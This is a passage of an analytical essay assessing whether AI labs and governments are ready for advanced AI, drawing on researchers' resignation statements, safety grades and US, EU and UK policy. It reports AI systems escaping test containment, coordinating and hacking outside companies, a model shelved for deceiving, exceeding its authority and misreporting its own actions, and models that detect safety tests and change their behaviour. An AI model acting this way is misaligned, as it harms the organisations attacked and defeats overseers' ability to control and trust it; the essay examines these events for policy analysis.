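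OpenAI also has a good case that developers learn things from use that they cannot predict. The harm it feared from GPT-2 did not occur, so its caution now looks excessive, but thezvi replies that the fears look silly only in hindsight. OpenAI could not have known that the model was harmless without trying it, and a gradual release let it find out while it could still turn the model off. A developer that keeps control of its model has better options if something goes wrong, so it can reasonably be bolder than one that gives the model away.

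thezvi in fact agreed with iterative deployment for the models of the time, provided that OpenAI took proper precautions. His main objection was to the assumption that progress will stay smooth. At some level of ability, the methods that kept earlier models safe may stop working, and failures may become far more dangerous at the same point, because a model that can defeat its safeguards can also do more harm. The lessons from earlier models would then run out just when developers needed them most. This could happen even if abilities rose gradually. A model that gets past nine of ten barriers does no damage outside the lab, but a slightly better one gets past all ten.

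The same OpenAI document listed "defense in depth" among its core principles and described it as stacking safeguards "to create safety through redundancy". Nuclear plants work the same way. OpenAI had therefore accepted the principle behind Robinson's remedy on paper well before he left, which fits his view that the problem was its culture and not a missing rule.

His essay restarted an argument among people who had worked on the policy or watched it closely. Brundage said the approach might have made sense in the days of GPT-3 (2020), but people now linked many deaths to AI and the industry was rushing towards extinction-level risks. The commentator known as roon told him that he had nothing to regret and that iterative deployment had been a great success. Joshua Achiam, who had taken over some of Brundage's projects and left OpenAI in July 2026, sided with Robinson. He thought safety practices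 that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Roon could be right about the past and Achiam about the present. A company can have an excellent record of recovering from small failures, but that record is little evidence of how it would cope with a failure too large to recover from.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson replied to Robinson that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reports that the spokesperson also told Bloomberg that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

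OpenAI had good evidence for the part about holding back models. In the week the essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A company that cared only about the next launch would not have done that. The decision also goes some way towards meeting thezvi's earlier condition that developers should use iterative deployment partly "to figure out when to stop".

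The reply is weaker on whether OpenAI can always stop in time. OpenAI must notice that something is wrong, which is difficult if a model behaves differently when tested, and its controls must work. In the training run that Robinson described, the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown failed. Holding back a launch would not have helped there or in the Hugging Face attack, because both models caused trouble before release.

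That last fact also weakens Robinson's argument. OpenAI's published defence of iterative deployment is about releasing products, but the two failures he cited against it happened before release. They are better evidence for a broader complaint that OpenAI took the same approach to its internal research, strengthening controls only after something had gone wrong. The spokesperson's list of improvements begins with the security of research and testing, which suggests that the company saw weaknesses there too.

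Robinson could describe OpenAI's internal culture from experience, but he had much less evidence when he extended the charge to other companies. His one example from a rival was Anthropic's admission that it had switched off some of its safeguards through a configuration error. This shows that OpenAI was not the only lab making such mistakes, but a single error cannot show that Anthropic had the same culture.

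## The claim that no lab is ready

Robinson extended his charge from OpenAI to the whole industry, though he had little direct knowledge of OpenAI's rivals. Steven Adler had done the same in January 2025, when he announced that he had left OpenAI after four years. "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today," he wrote on X, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. He added that racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time.

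Adler had led safety work on product launches and on speculative long-term systems, so he knew how OpenAI made its current models behave and how it hoped to handle later ones. But his claim also covers companies he had not seen from the inside, and its meaning depends on the word "solution", which people in the field use in very different ways.

### What would count as a solution

If a solution means a guarantee that an AI system will never act against its developers' intentions, nobody has one, but nobody has such a guarantee for aircraft or bank security either. If it means methods that make today's models behave acceptably most of the time, the labs arguably had a solution already. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said something close to this ten months after Adler's post, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay published under the username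 evhub. He thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", and said he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want on reflection over what an average person would want.

Adler was writing about a race to AGI, so he most likely meant a method that developers have good reason to trust on systems at least as capable as people. Hubinger agreed that no such method existed, as his title shows. He saw the easy version of the problem as training away bad behaviour that is obvious. The problem gets harder once models do work that people can't check, because a developer who can't tell good behaviour from bad doesn't know what to reward.

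A lab might also manage without a solution for a while. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes handling the problem from avoiding it. People avoid it as long as nobody builds superintelligent agents, as is the case now. The essay points out that unless people avoid building them forever, they will eventually have to handle the problem or they will fail.

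A lab with no solution could still be ready in a limited sense if it could recognise when its methods no longer work and would stop at that point. Unless the labs would carry on regardless, Adler's sentence does not show that no lab is ready. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence about whether labs are able and willing to stop, as well as evidence about their science.

### How one person can speak for every lab

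Adler could not have inspected unpublished research at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but he could reasonably infer that neither had solved alignment. Alignment researchers publish much of their work, move between companies and comment on one another's drafts, so a breakthrough would be hard to hide. A lab would also have little reason to hide one, since a company that could show its AI was safe would attract customers and face friendlier regulators. A lab might keep the method secret if the method also made its models more useful, but even then its own alignment researchers would presumably stop calling the problem unsolved.

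By the autumn of 2026, the alignment researchers Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, and Chughtai and Engels, who had just left Google DeepMind, had said much the same as Adler. Their opinions are not fully independent, because they read the same papers and discuss them with one another. Hubinger, for example, thanked Marks for comments and discussions. But each of them could see unpublished work at his own lab that Adler could not.

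None of the ten exit statements came from researchers at Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer. This gap in the evidence is probably not serious, because a company with a much smaller safety effort is unlikely to have solved a problem that companies with larger ones could not.

### Coxon's comparison

Jacob Coxon had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he could compare the two labs from experience. He announced his resignation on X in September 2026. The Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) dates the post to Tuesday, 8 September, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives Monday.

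*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the whole thread. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but gave a different explanation for each. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first". In his account, they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves despite the risk.

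This comparison casts doubt on the remedy Leike and Robinson had in mind. Both blamed OpenAI's culture, which implies that a lab with a better culture would behave differently. Coxon says that Anthropic had much of what they wanted, since its staff took the danger seriously, but that it was racing anyway. If he is right, taking the danger seriously is not enough to make a lab ready.

The reasoning he attributed to Anthropic has some merit. If someone is going to build superintelligence soon, it may well be better for the most careful company to do it. But every lab can believe that it is the careful one, and each then hurries because of the others. Coxon thought that trying to solve alignment at speed would require "extraordinary confidence" that there was no better course. He saw a possible alternative in agreements between American labs to control the pace, which he thought the attack on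 Hugging Face had made more viable. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about whether the labs can slow down together, and neither thinks that anyone has solved alignment.

Acting irresponsibly is also not quite the same as being unready. Coxon came closest to a claim about readiness when he asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". In asking this, he assumed that neither lab had that understanding. He was not an alignment researcher, so his word on this point counts for less than Hubinger's. But a pretraining researcher can notice as well as anyone whether colleagues take a danger seriously. His knowledge of OpenAI was older than his knowledge of the other lab, though,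 and one employee sees only part of a large company.

### Two employees who agreed and stayed

Coxon also wrote that senior people at the labs choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private. Two Anthropic employees then supported him publicly while keeping their jobs. One of them, Hubinger, wrote, "Jacob is correct here," according to Nolan. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

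Hubinger's last two points are more precise than anything in Brundage's farewell post. Brundage never said how capable the AI would have to be, and he left open whether anyone was on track. Hubinger named the lab, the level of AI and the missing ability, and cautiously said the lab was not on track. He was also one of the people responsible for producing the plan.

Hubinger's percentage is harder to interpret. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, so agreeing with Coxon did not commit him to the shorter timetable. His estimate also allows up to a 90 percent chance that people survive. He could believe that a plan will turn up in time, that superintelligence will take longer than ten years, or that an unprepared lab might be lucky.

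Nolan compares his figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 percent when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the answer to the narrower question should have been lower. Because the answers are so sensitive to wording, such estimates can show that an expert is worried but not exactly how much.

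Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Such a method might remove nine-tenths of a model's bad behaviour and still be unreliable, because nobody can predict when the remaining tenth will appear or whether the method will work on the next model. Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This fits Brundage's remark in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute his verdict.

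### The AI Safety Index

The best outside check on these claims is the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and gave it to seven reviewers, most of them academics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the evidence was largely public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey.

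The reviewers graded companies in six areas, using absolute standards rather than ranking them against one another. Not every reviewer graded every area, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The Institute then averaged the grades.

One of the six areas, existential safety, is close to what Brundage meant by readiness. It covers how well each company is prepared for extreme risks from future AI that matches or surpasses humans. Reviewers looked at each company's strategy, its controls on models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers.

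| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Institute's summary gives C− as the highest grade for existential safety, but the highest in its own table is D+. Its reviewers acknowledged constructive attempts at several companies but judged them "entirely inadequate". They objected that "detection is not prevention", and so were sceptical of two favourite approaches: interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model) and monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

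The grades have hardly changed. Anthropic's D+ was also the best grade in the first edition, in late 2024. The top grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition was a D, and The Independent reported that no company scored above a D that winter. The panel and the indicators have changed a little between editions, so differences of half a grade aren't meaningful. But AI became far more capable over those eighteen months, and the reviewers saw no comparable improvement in the companies' plans for it.

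The Index calls for some caution, partly because some of its reviewers, like the Institute, have taken strong positions on AI risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that the AGI race was a race "towards the edge of a cliff", and Nolan printed the remark alongside Adler's. David Krueger, another reviewer, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. The Institute also concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell whether a company has a poor strategy or has publicised its strategy poorly.

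The grades show only that no company has published a convincing plan. A lab might have a better one in private, but Hubinger's post makes that unlikely for Anthropic, which has the highest overall grade. He knew the company's unpublished work and said there was no plan yet.

The Index also names specific failings, which Brundage did not do. The Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and to assess a model's risks before, rather than after, staff use it widely. At Google DeepMind, the Institute could not establish which internal body can halt a release without the executives' agreement. A company could fix these failings without new science, unlike the lack of an alignment method.

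The most important finding for Adler's claim is that four AI companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, explained the changes in an interview with Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds. Under the latest version, it will only consider a pause if its competitors do the same. OpenAI attached similar conditions to its pledge, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped theirs.

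A lab can defend this change by arguing that if one company stops alone, a less careful one will take its place. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, accepted much of that argument when he spoke to Krishan. He said people inside the labs feel trapped because competitors would overtake any company that stopped, and he concluded that only binding standards for everyone would work. But the defence concedes Adler's point, because a lab that has no solution and will not stop by itself is relying on other people to make it ready.

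### Models that escaped their tests

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect what happened that summer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), a post by the lab critics Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, gives a short chronology. AI agents inside OpenAI began breaking loose in May and soon reached the internet. In July they started hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed the attacks only at the end of that month, and in August they turned out to have been worse than its first announcements implied.

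The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic made their announcements about a week apart. Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to an AP headline that accompanies Huamani's story.

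Marks cited these events as evidence for his view, pointing out that nobody had asked the models to break into real companies. Others object to how the events are described. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, argues that "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important questions. The tests often measured hacking ability, so the models arguably did roughly what their developers had set them to do, but in the wrong place. On this view, the main failure was in containment rather than the models' aims.

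The explanation for the models' behaviour has less bearing on whether the labs were ready than it might seem. Brundage's definition of readiness includes developing AI safely, and a lab that trains a model to hack and cannot confine it fails that test regardless. The models were also far short of superintelligence, and a company that cannot keep a present-day model inside a test has little basis for confidence about a much more capable one.

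Still, the incidents do not prove that *no* lab is ready, because they involved only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind may have had better containment, run fewer dangerous tests, or been lucky. Moody reports that during security tests of frontier models by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. Evidently, companies in a hurry to launch products are not the only ones that have difficulty containing such agents.

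Both labs paused some of their work in response. Huamani writes that they paused some evaluations while adding monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan writes that they took steps to pause training during their investigations. Nolan adds that the companies acted partly in response to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for ways to slow automated AI development. So outside events and pressure from staff can make a lab pause some of its work, at least briefly.

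The pauses were limited, however. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, about a month after it disclosed the attacks, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, then its best public model. Its first repairs were evidently incomplete, because the controls failed again in the training run that Robinson described, after OpenAI had tightened its security.

### The launch OpenAI called off

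On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the original Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what people had asked without checking back for further instructions. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether a model stays within its authority and the other of whether it accurately reports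 what it has done.

This can count as a safeguard that worked, because OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted while competing closely with Anthropic and preparing to go public.

OpenAI's test results can also count as evidence that the company was unready. It had set out to build a better model, but shortly before the launch it found that the new model was more capable and less honest about its own actions. Had OpenAI known how to align its models reliably, it would not have made this discovery so close to release. The tests detected the problem without giving the company a way to train a model that didn't have it.

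Both readings are correct, because they concern different tasks in Brundage's definition. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI could avoid *deploying* a model it had found to be unsafe, but poor evidence that it could *develop* such a model safely, since staff had already been running it. Jain seemed to recognise the distinction when she said, according to Ray, that OpenAI wants its development work to be safe inside the company as well as after a release.

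A single success also cannot show how often the tests would fail. OpenAI's evaluations caught a model whose deception was visible enough to measure. A model that concealed its behaviour better might have passed, and the public would have heard only about a successful launch.

### Is "solution" the wrong bar?

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reply more generally that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually seem to follow their users' intentions better. If so, Adler's warning matters less each year, even though nobody has found a solution.

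A hypothetical example shows how strong this reply could be. Suppose a company puts two successive models through 100 tests in a closed environment, and the older model goes out of bounds in 36 of them and the newer one in only 3.

A twelvefold reduction would be large for a "nudge", and it would address the kind of failure that embarrassed the labs in the summer of 2026. But such progress is not automatic, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

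Even this result may be less reassuring than it looks, since the newer model might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page of news summaries, reports that OpenAI has said newer models increasingly notice safety tests and change their answers accordingly.

A lower failure rate also does not necessarily mean less danger. The expected harm from a model is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. If failures become twelve times rarer but the average failure does twenty times as much damage, the expected harm goes up by two-thirds. According to Nolan, executives at the labs concede that the consequences can be more severe when a more powerful model departs from its users' intentions.

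The labs could still object that "solution" is the wrong word for Adler to use. Nobody has a solution to metal fatigue, yet engineers build safe bridges by knowing how much load the metal can take and staying well below it. OpenAI's spokesperson made this kind of argument after Robinson's essay appeared, telling Bloomberg, as Constantin reported, that the company keeps its models within what it can safely manage. By that standard, a lab is ready for its next model if it can manage that model. It doesn't need a theory that covers superintelligence, and it can learn from small failures along the way.

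This is a sensible standard for current AI, and it fits Brundage's view that capability rises gradually. But an engineer can calculate a bridge's limit before anyone drives over it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic discovered the limits of their containment in the summer of 2026 by exceeding them. A lab that follows the lower standard must be able to tell when it is approaching the limit and stop when it gets there, perhaps for a long time.

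How long a lab would need to become ready depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and informed people disagree about that. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who also criticised OpenAI's safety philosophy under the name thezvi, thinks Anthropic looks good if the problem is difficult but within reach of its present approach. If the labs mainly need competent operations and staff who care about safety, he thinks Anthropic can manage that. If the problem goes well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

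In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critic writing as CA23 tries to work out what Anthropic would do in the harder case. According to CA23, the company apparently plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to amount to less than a month and considers the strategy deeply flawed, but credits Anthropic with one of the few plans that anyone has laid out in full. This does not contradict Hubinger, because a plan to buy time for alignment research is not a plan for aligning superintelligence.

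## The claim that the world is not ready

If Anthropic does plan to pause near the limit of what it can control and use its lead for alignment research, it will depend on people outside the company. A rival could catch up during the pause, or a foreign government could steal the model. If the research succeeded, someone would still have to decide who may use a very powerful and perfectly obedient system, and what happens to the people whose work it takes over. No lab can settle those questions alone, which is why Brundage made a separate claim about the world's readiness.

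Either claim can be true without the other. A lab might find a reliable way to align its models and then sell them in a country where no law limits what customers may order them to do. If no lab can align a model, a country whose inspectors can recognise an unsafe model and stop its training is still ready to prevent a disaster, although it will go without that model's benefits.

The evidence is also different, because a lab's readiness depends largely on unpublished research and private decisions, whereas legislatures publish their laws and budgets. An insider's word therefore adds less to the claim about the world. Brundage knew far more than most people about OpenAI's gaps, but anyone could look up how much Congress was spending on AI safety. The claim is still hard to check because "the world" is too big to assess all at once.

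### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma made the broadest version of the claim in his letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises" (quoted in The American Bazaar). He came closest to a claim about readiness when he said humanity seemed to be nearing a threshold at which its wisdom would have to keep pace with its power (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

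It is hard to imagine what evidence would disprove this claim. Researchers can measure some of humanity's capacity to affect the world, such as energy use and computing power, but nobody has a comparable measure of wisdom. Sharma gave no date for the threshold and did not name anyone who had to become wiser. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter's four footnotes and closing poem, and its complaint that the letter is vague is fair.

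Sharma was well placed to make a narrower claim. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that he had led the Safeguards Research Team since early 2025, developed defences against bioterrorists who use AI, and written one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He could have said whether health services would cope with an AI-assisted bioterrorist attack, and other experts could then have agreed or disagreed.

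Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which The American Bazaar took as a hint about Anthropic. But he added that he had seen this in himself and in wider society as well as at the company, so the remark is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular.

His breadth has some merit. If crises are interconnected, each part of a society could be ready on its own and the society as a whole could still be unprepared. Britain had a small example in late November 2026, when attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. If a country relied on this department to support people who lose their jobs to AI,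 it would also need to protect the department from criminals who use AI.

### Five parts that can be checked

Dividing the world into parts loses some of these connections, but it produces claims that can turn out to be wrong. Five parts cover most of what the leavers worried about:

- Law and regulators. Does anyone have the legal power to inspect a dangerous model and stop its release or training?
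- Technical capacity. Do governments employ enough people who can judge a model without relying on its developer?
- Agreement between countries. If one country restrains its labs, will others restrain theirs?
- The labour market and public services. Can people who lose work to AI keep an income, and can public offices handle the demand?
- Defence against misuse. Can hospitals, banks and government departments withstand attackers who use AI?

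On jobs, Brundage mostly raised questions. He expected AI to automate remote work first, and he worried about people who desperately want a job. He asked how a "robot tax" would compare with a tax on computing power, and called for research on this. A government can hardly have the right tax in place before economists have worked out which one it is, so policy on jobs was clearly unready in 2024.

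Elsewhere he was more specific. He asked Congress to "robustly" fund the US AI Safety Institute, so that the government could think more clearly about AI policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so that officials would know what happens to advanced AI chips after companies export them. He also said he might help with the early implementation of the EU's AI Act, and he wanted countries to cooperate on safety. It is harder to say whether these last two were fulfilled, because one was a plan and the other a hope.

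He chose existing agencies and laws because he thought dozens of companies would have AI capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most, which left little time to set up new institutions.

### The two American agencies

Both agencies were due for large increases under the Trump administration's budget request for 2027, but from low starting points.

| Agency | 2026 budget | Request for 2027 |
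|---|---|---|
| Former US AI Safety Institute | $10–11 million | $28 million |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | $235 million | $450 million |
| of which enforcement | $122 million | $301 million |

The AI Safety Institute lost the word "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and the institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still say AI. The order makes official claims about readiness harder to interpret, because an American official who says the country is prepared for superintelligence may now mean today's chatbots.

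ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The request for $28 million, still only about a third of the British figure, appears in budget slides from NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes CAISSI. The slides describe the extra money as a way to speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign competitors, which is quite different from Brundage's reason for wanting it. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, so CAISSI might have more money but fewer NIST experts to consult.

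CAISSI had problems with leadership as well as money in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, July 2026). Since then the head of NIST has also run CAISSI. CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

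The White House has meanwhile taken closer control of CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that three senior CAISSI officials were to start reporting to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the centre may gain influence and perhaps funding.

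A president may still act on a test report that nobody outside the government can read, so the end of publication does not prove that the government knows less than before, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. The administration's policy gives them little reassurance. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the White House has not explained how it will check that they comply.

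Congress could make CAISSI more secure by establishing it in law. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But wider legislation had stalled by September, when some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports. The centre still exists, but it has a small budget and no permanent head, so on the evidence of 2026 Brundage did not get his first request.

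BIS, which Brundage had called "severely understaffed and underfunded", did better. Congress raised its budget by 25 percent for 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for an increase. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the bureau's funding had already roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and that its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

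BIS has grown, but it still has too few staff for its work. Kessler (2026), who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that his enforcement officials were "overburdened", with more cases and leads than they could handle. He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The request he was defending would raise it from 299 positions to 669, and the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. A single order of magnitude would mean almost 3,000 positions, so by his standard the unit would still be far too small even if Congress granted the whole request. Congress has the final say, as Torres (2026) notes in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

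More money may not be enough either. Brundage assumed that the government did not know where the chips were going, and that a better-funded bureau would find out. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials of the Commerce Department, which contains BIS, allege that it had evidence of smuggling and failed to act on it. If they are right, the department was partly unwilling to act, which a bigger budget does not fix. The department did issue a rule on 16 November to close a loophole in the export controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, so the department acted only after the matter had become public.

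### The European Union's powers

The clearest progress since October 2024 has come in Europe. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT) took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

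These powers work best against a company that wants to sell a dangerous product in Europe. They are less useful against a company that trains a dangerous model in California and has not released it. The models that attacked Hugging Face and other organisations got loose during testing, before release. By October 2026 some lawyers were arguing that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to another report in The Next Web. If they are right, the EU has prepared for unsafe products but not for accidents during development, the stage that Robinson's evidence against OpenAI also came from.

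The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may commit themselves to ineffective measures if they legislate early, but may act too late to prevent harm if they wait for better evidence.

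British politicians faced the same dilemma after the Hugging Face attack. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) reproduces a letter of 4 September in which Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and which rules required companies to report such incidents. Even a regulator with good staff is poorly placed to respond if it learns about an escaped model only when the developer chooses to mention it.

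### Agreement between countries

Brundage thought that Western countries would very likely stay ahead of China in AI, but that cooperation would be essential anyway. He argued that autocratic countries had enough computing power and ingenuity to build very sophisticated systems, so winning the race would not remove the danger. He also expected that a race mentality would encourage people to cut corners on safety and would increase the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

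The most ambitious recent proposal is the Manchester Compact, which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November 2026. Britain hopes to agree it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. It has four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
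3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Governments could achieve the second guardrail by passing laws. The third is harder because a company or country must show it is complying without revealing secrets that others could copy or misuse. Brundage described the same difficulty as a major barrier to arms control agreements. The first guardrail includes much of the alignment problem, which governments cannot solve through laws or agreements.

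Burnham had good reason to know this, because the AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's counterpart to CAISSI, had written to him the day before. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Britain has built much of the technical capacity that Brundage wanted for the United States, and its experts have used it to confirm that the labs lack a proven method for making such systems safe. Good advisers make a government better prepared, because they can tell it when to worry. But if it is unwilling to stop the labs, its readiness still depends on scientific knowledge that nobody has.

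The Compact also needs signatures, and Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that it will not work without those of the United States and China. Britain has some access to both countries, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with them as they develop more powerful agents. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. That order makes some sense because a British law would have limited power over companies that train their models abroad, but if the talks fail, Britain could be left with neither a treaty nor a law. In December 2026, cooperation was still mostly a proposal, so this part of Brundage's list had progressed least.

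### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how soon AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. Their view differs from the conclusion a reader could draw from all this, that governments need to catch up with the labs before it is too late.

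Before a hospital can use a model that reads scans better than any doctor, it has to connect the model to patient records, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff, and a regulator may have to approve the model. Each step takes time and gives somebody a chance to notice a problem and refuse to go on. If most uses of AI are like this, society has more time and more control than the departing researchers think.

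The three also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would produce superintelligence.

They agree with the leavers about the present more than their tone suggests. They want institutions to reform, and they call societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. This implies that the world is not ready now. Brundage had made a related point in his farewell post, suggesting that useful applications of AI could make society "resilient to a higher level of AI being deployed or abused". Resilience is also a partial answer to the evidence dilemma, because secure computers and tested backups are worth having whichever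 forecast of AI turns out to be right.

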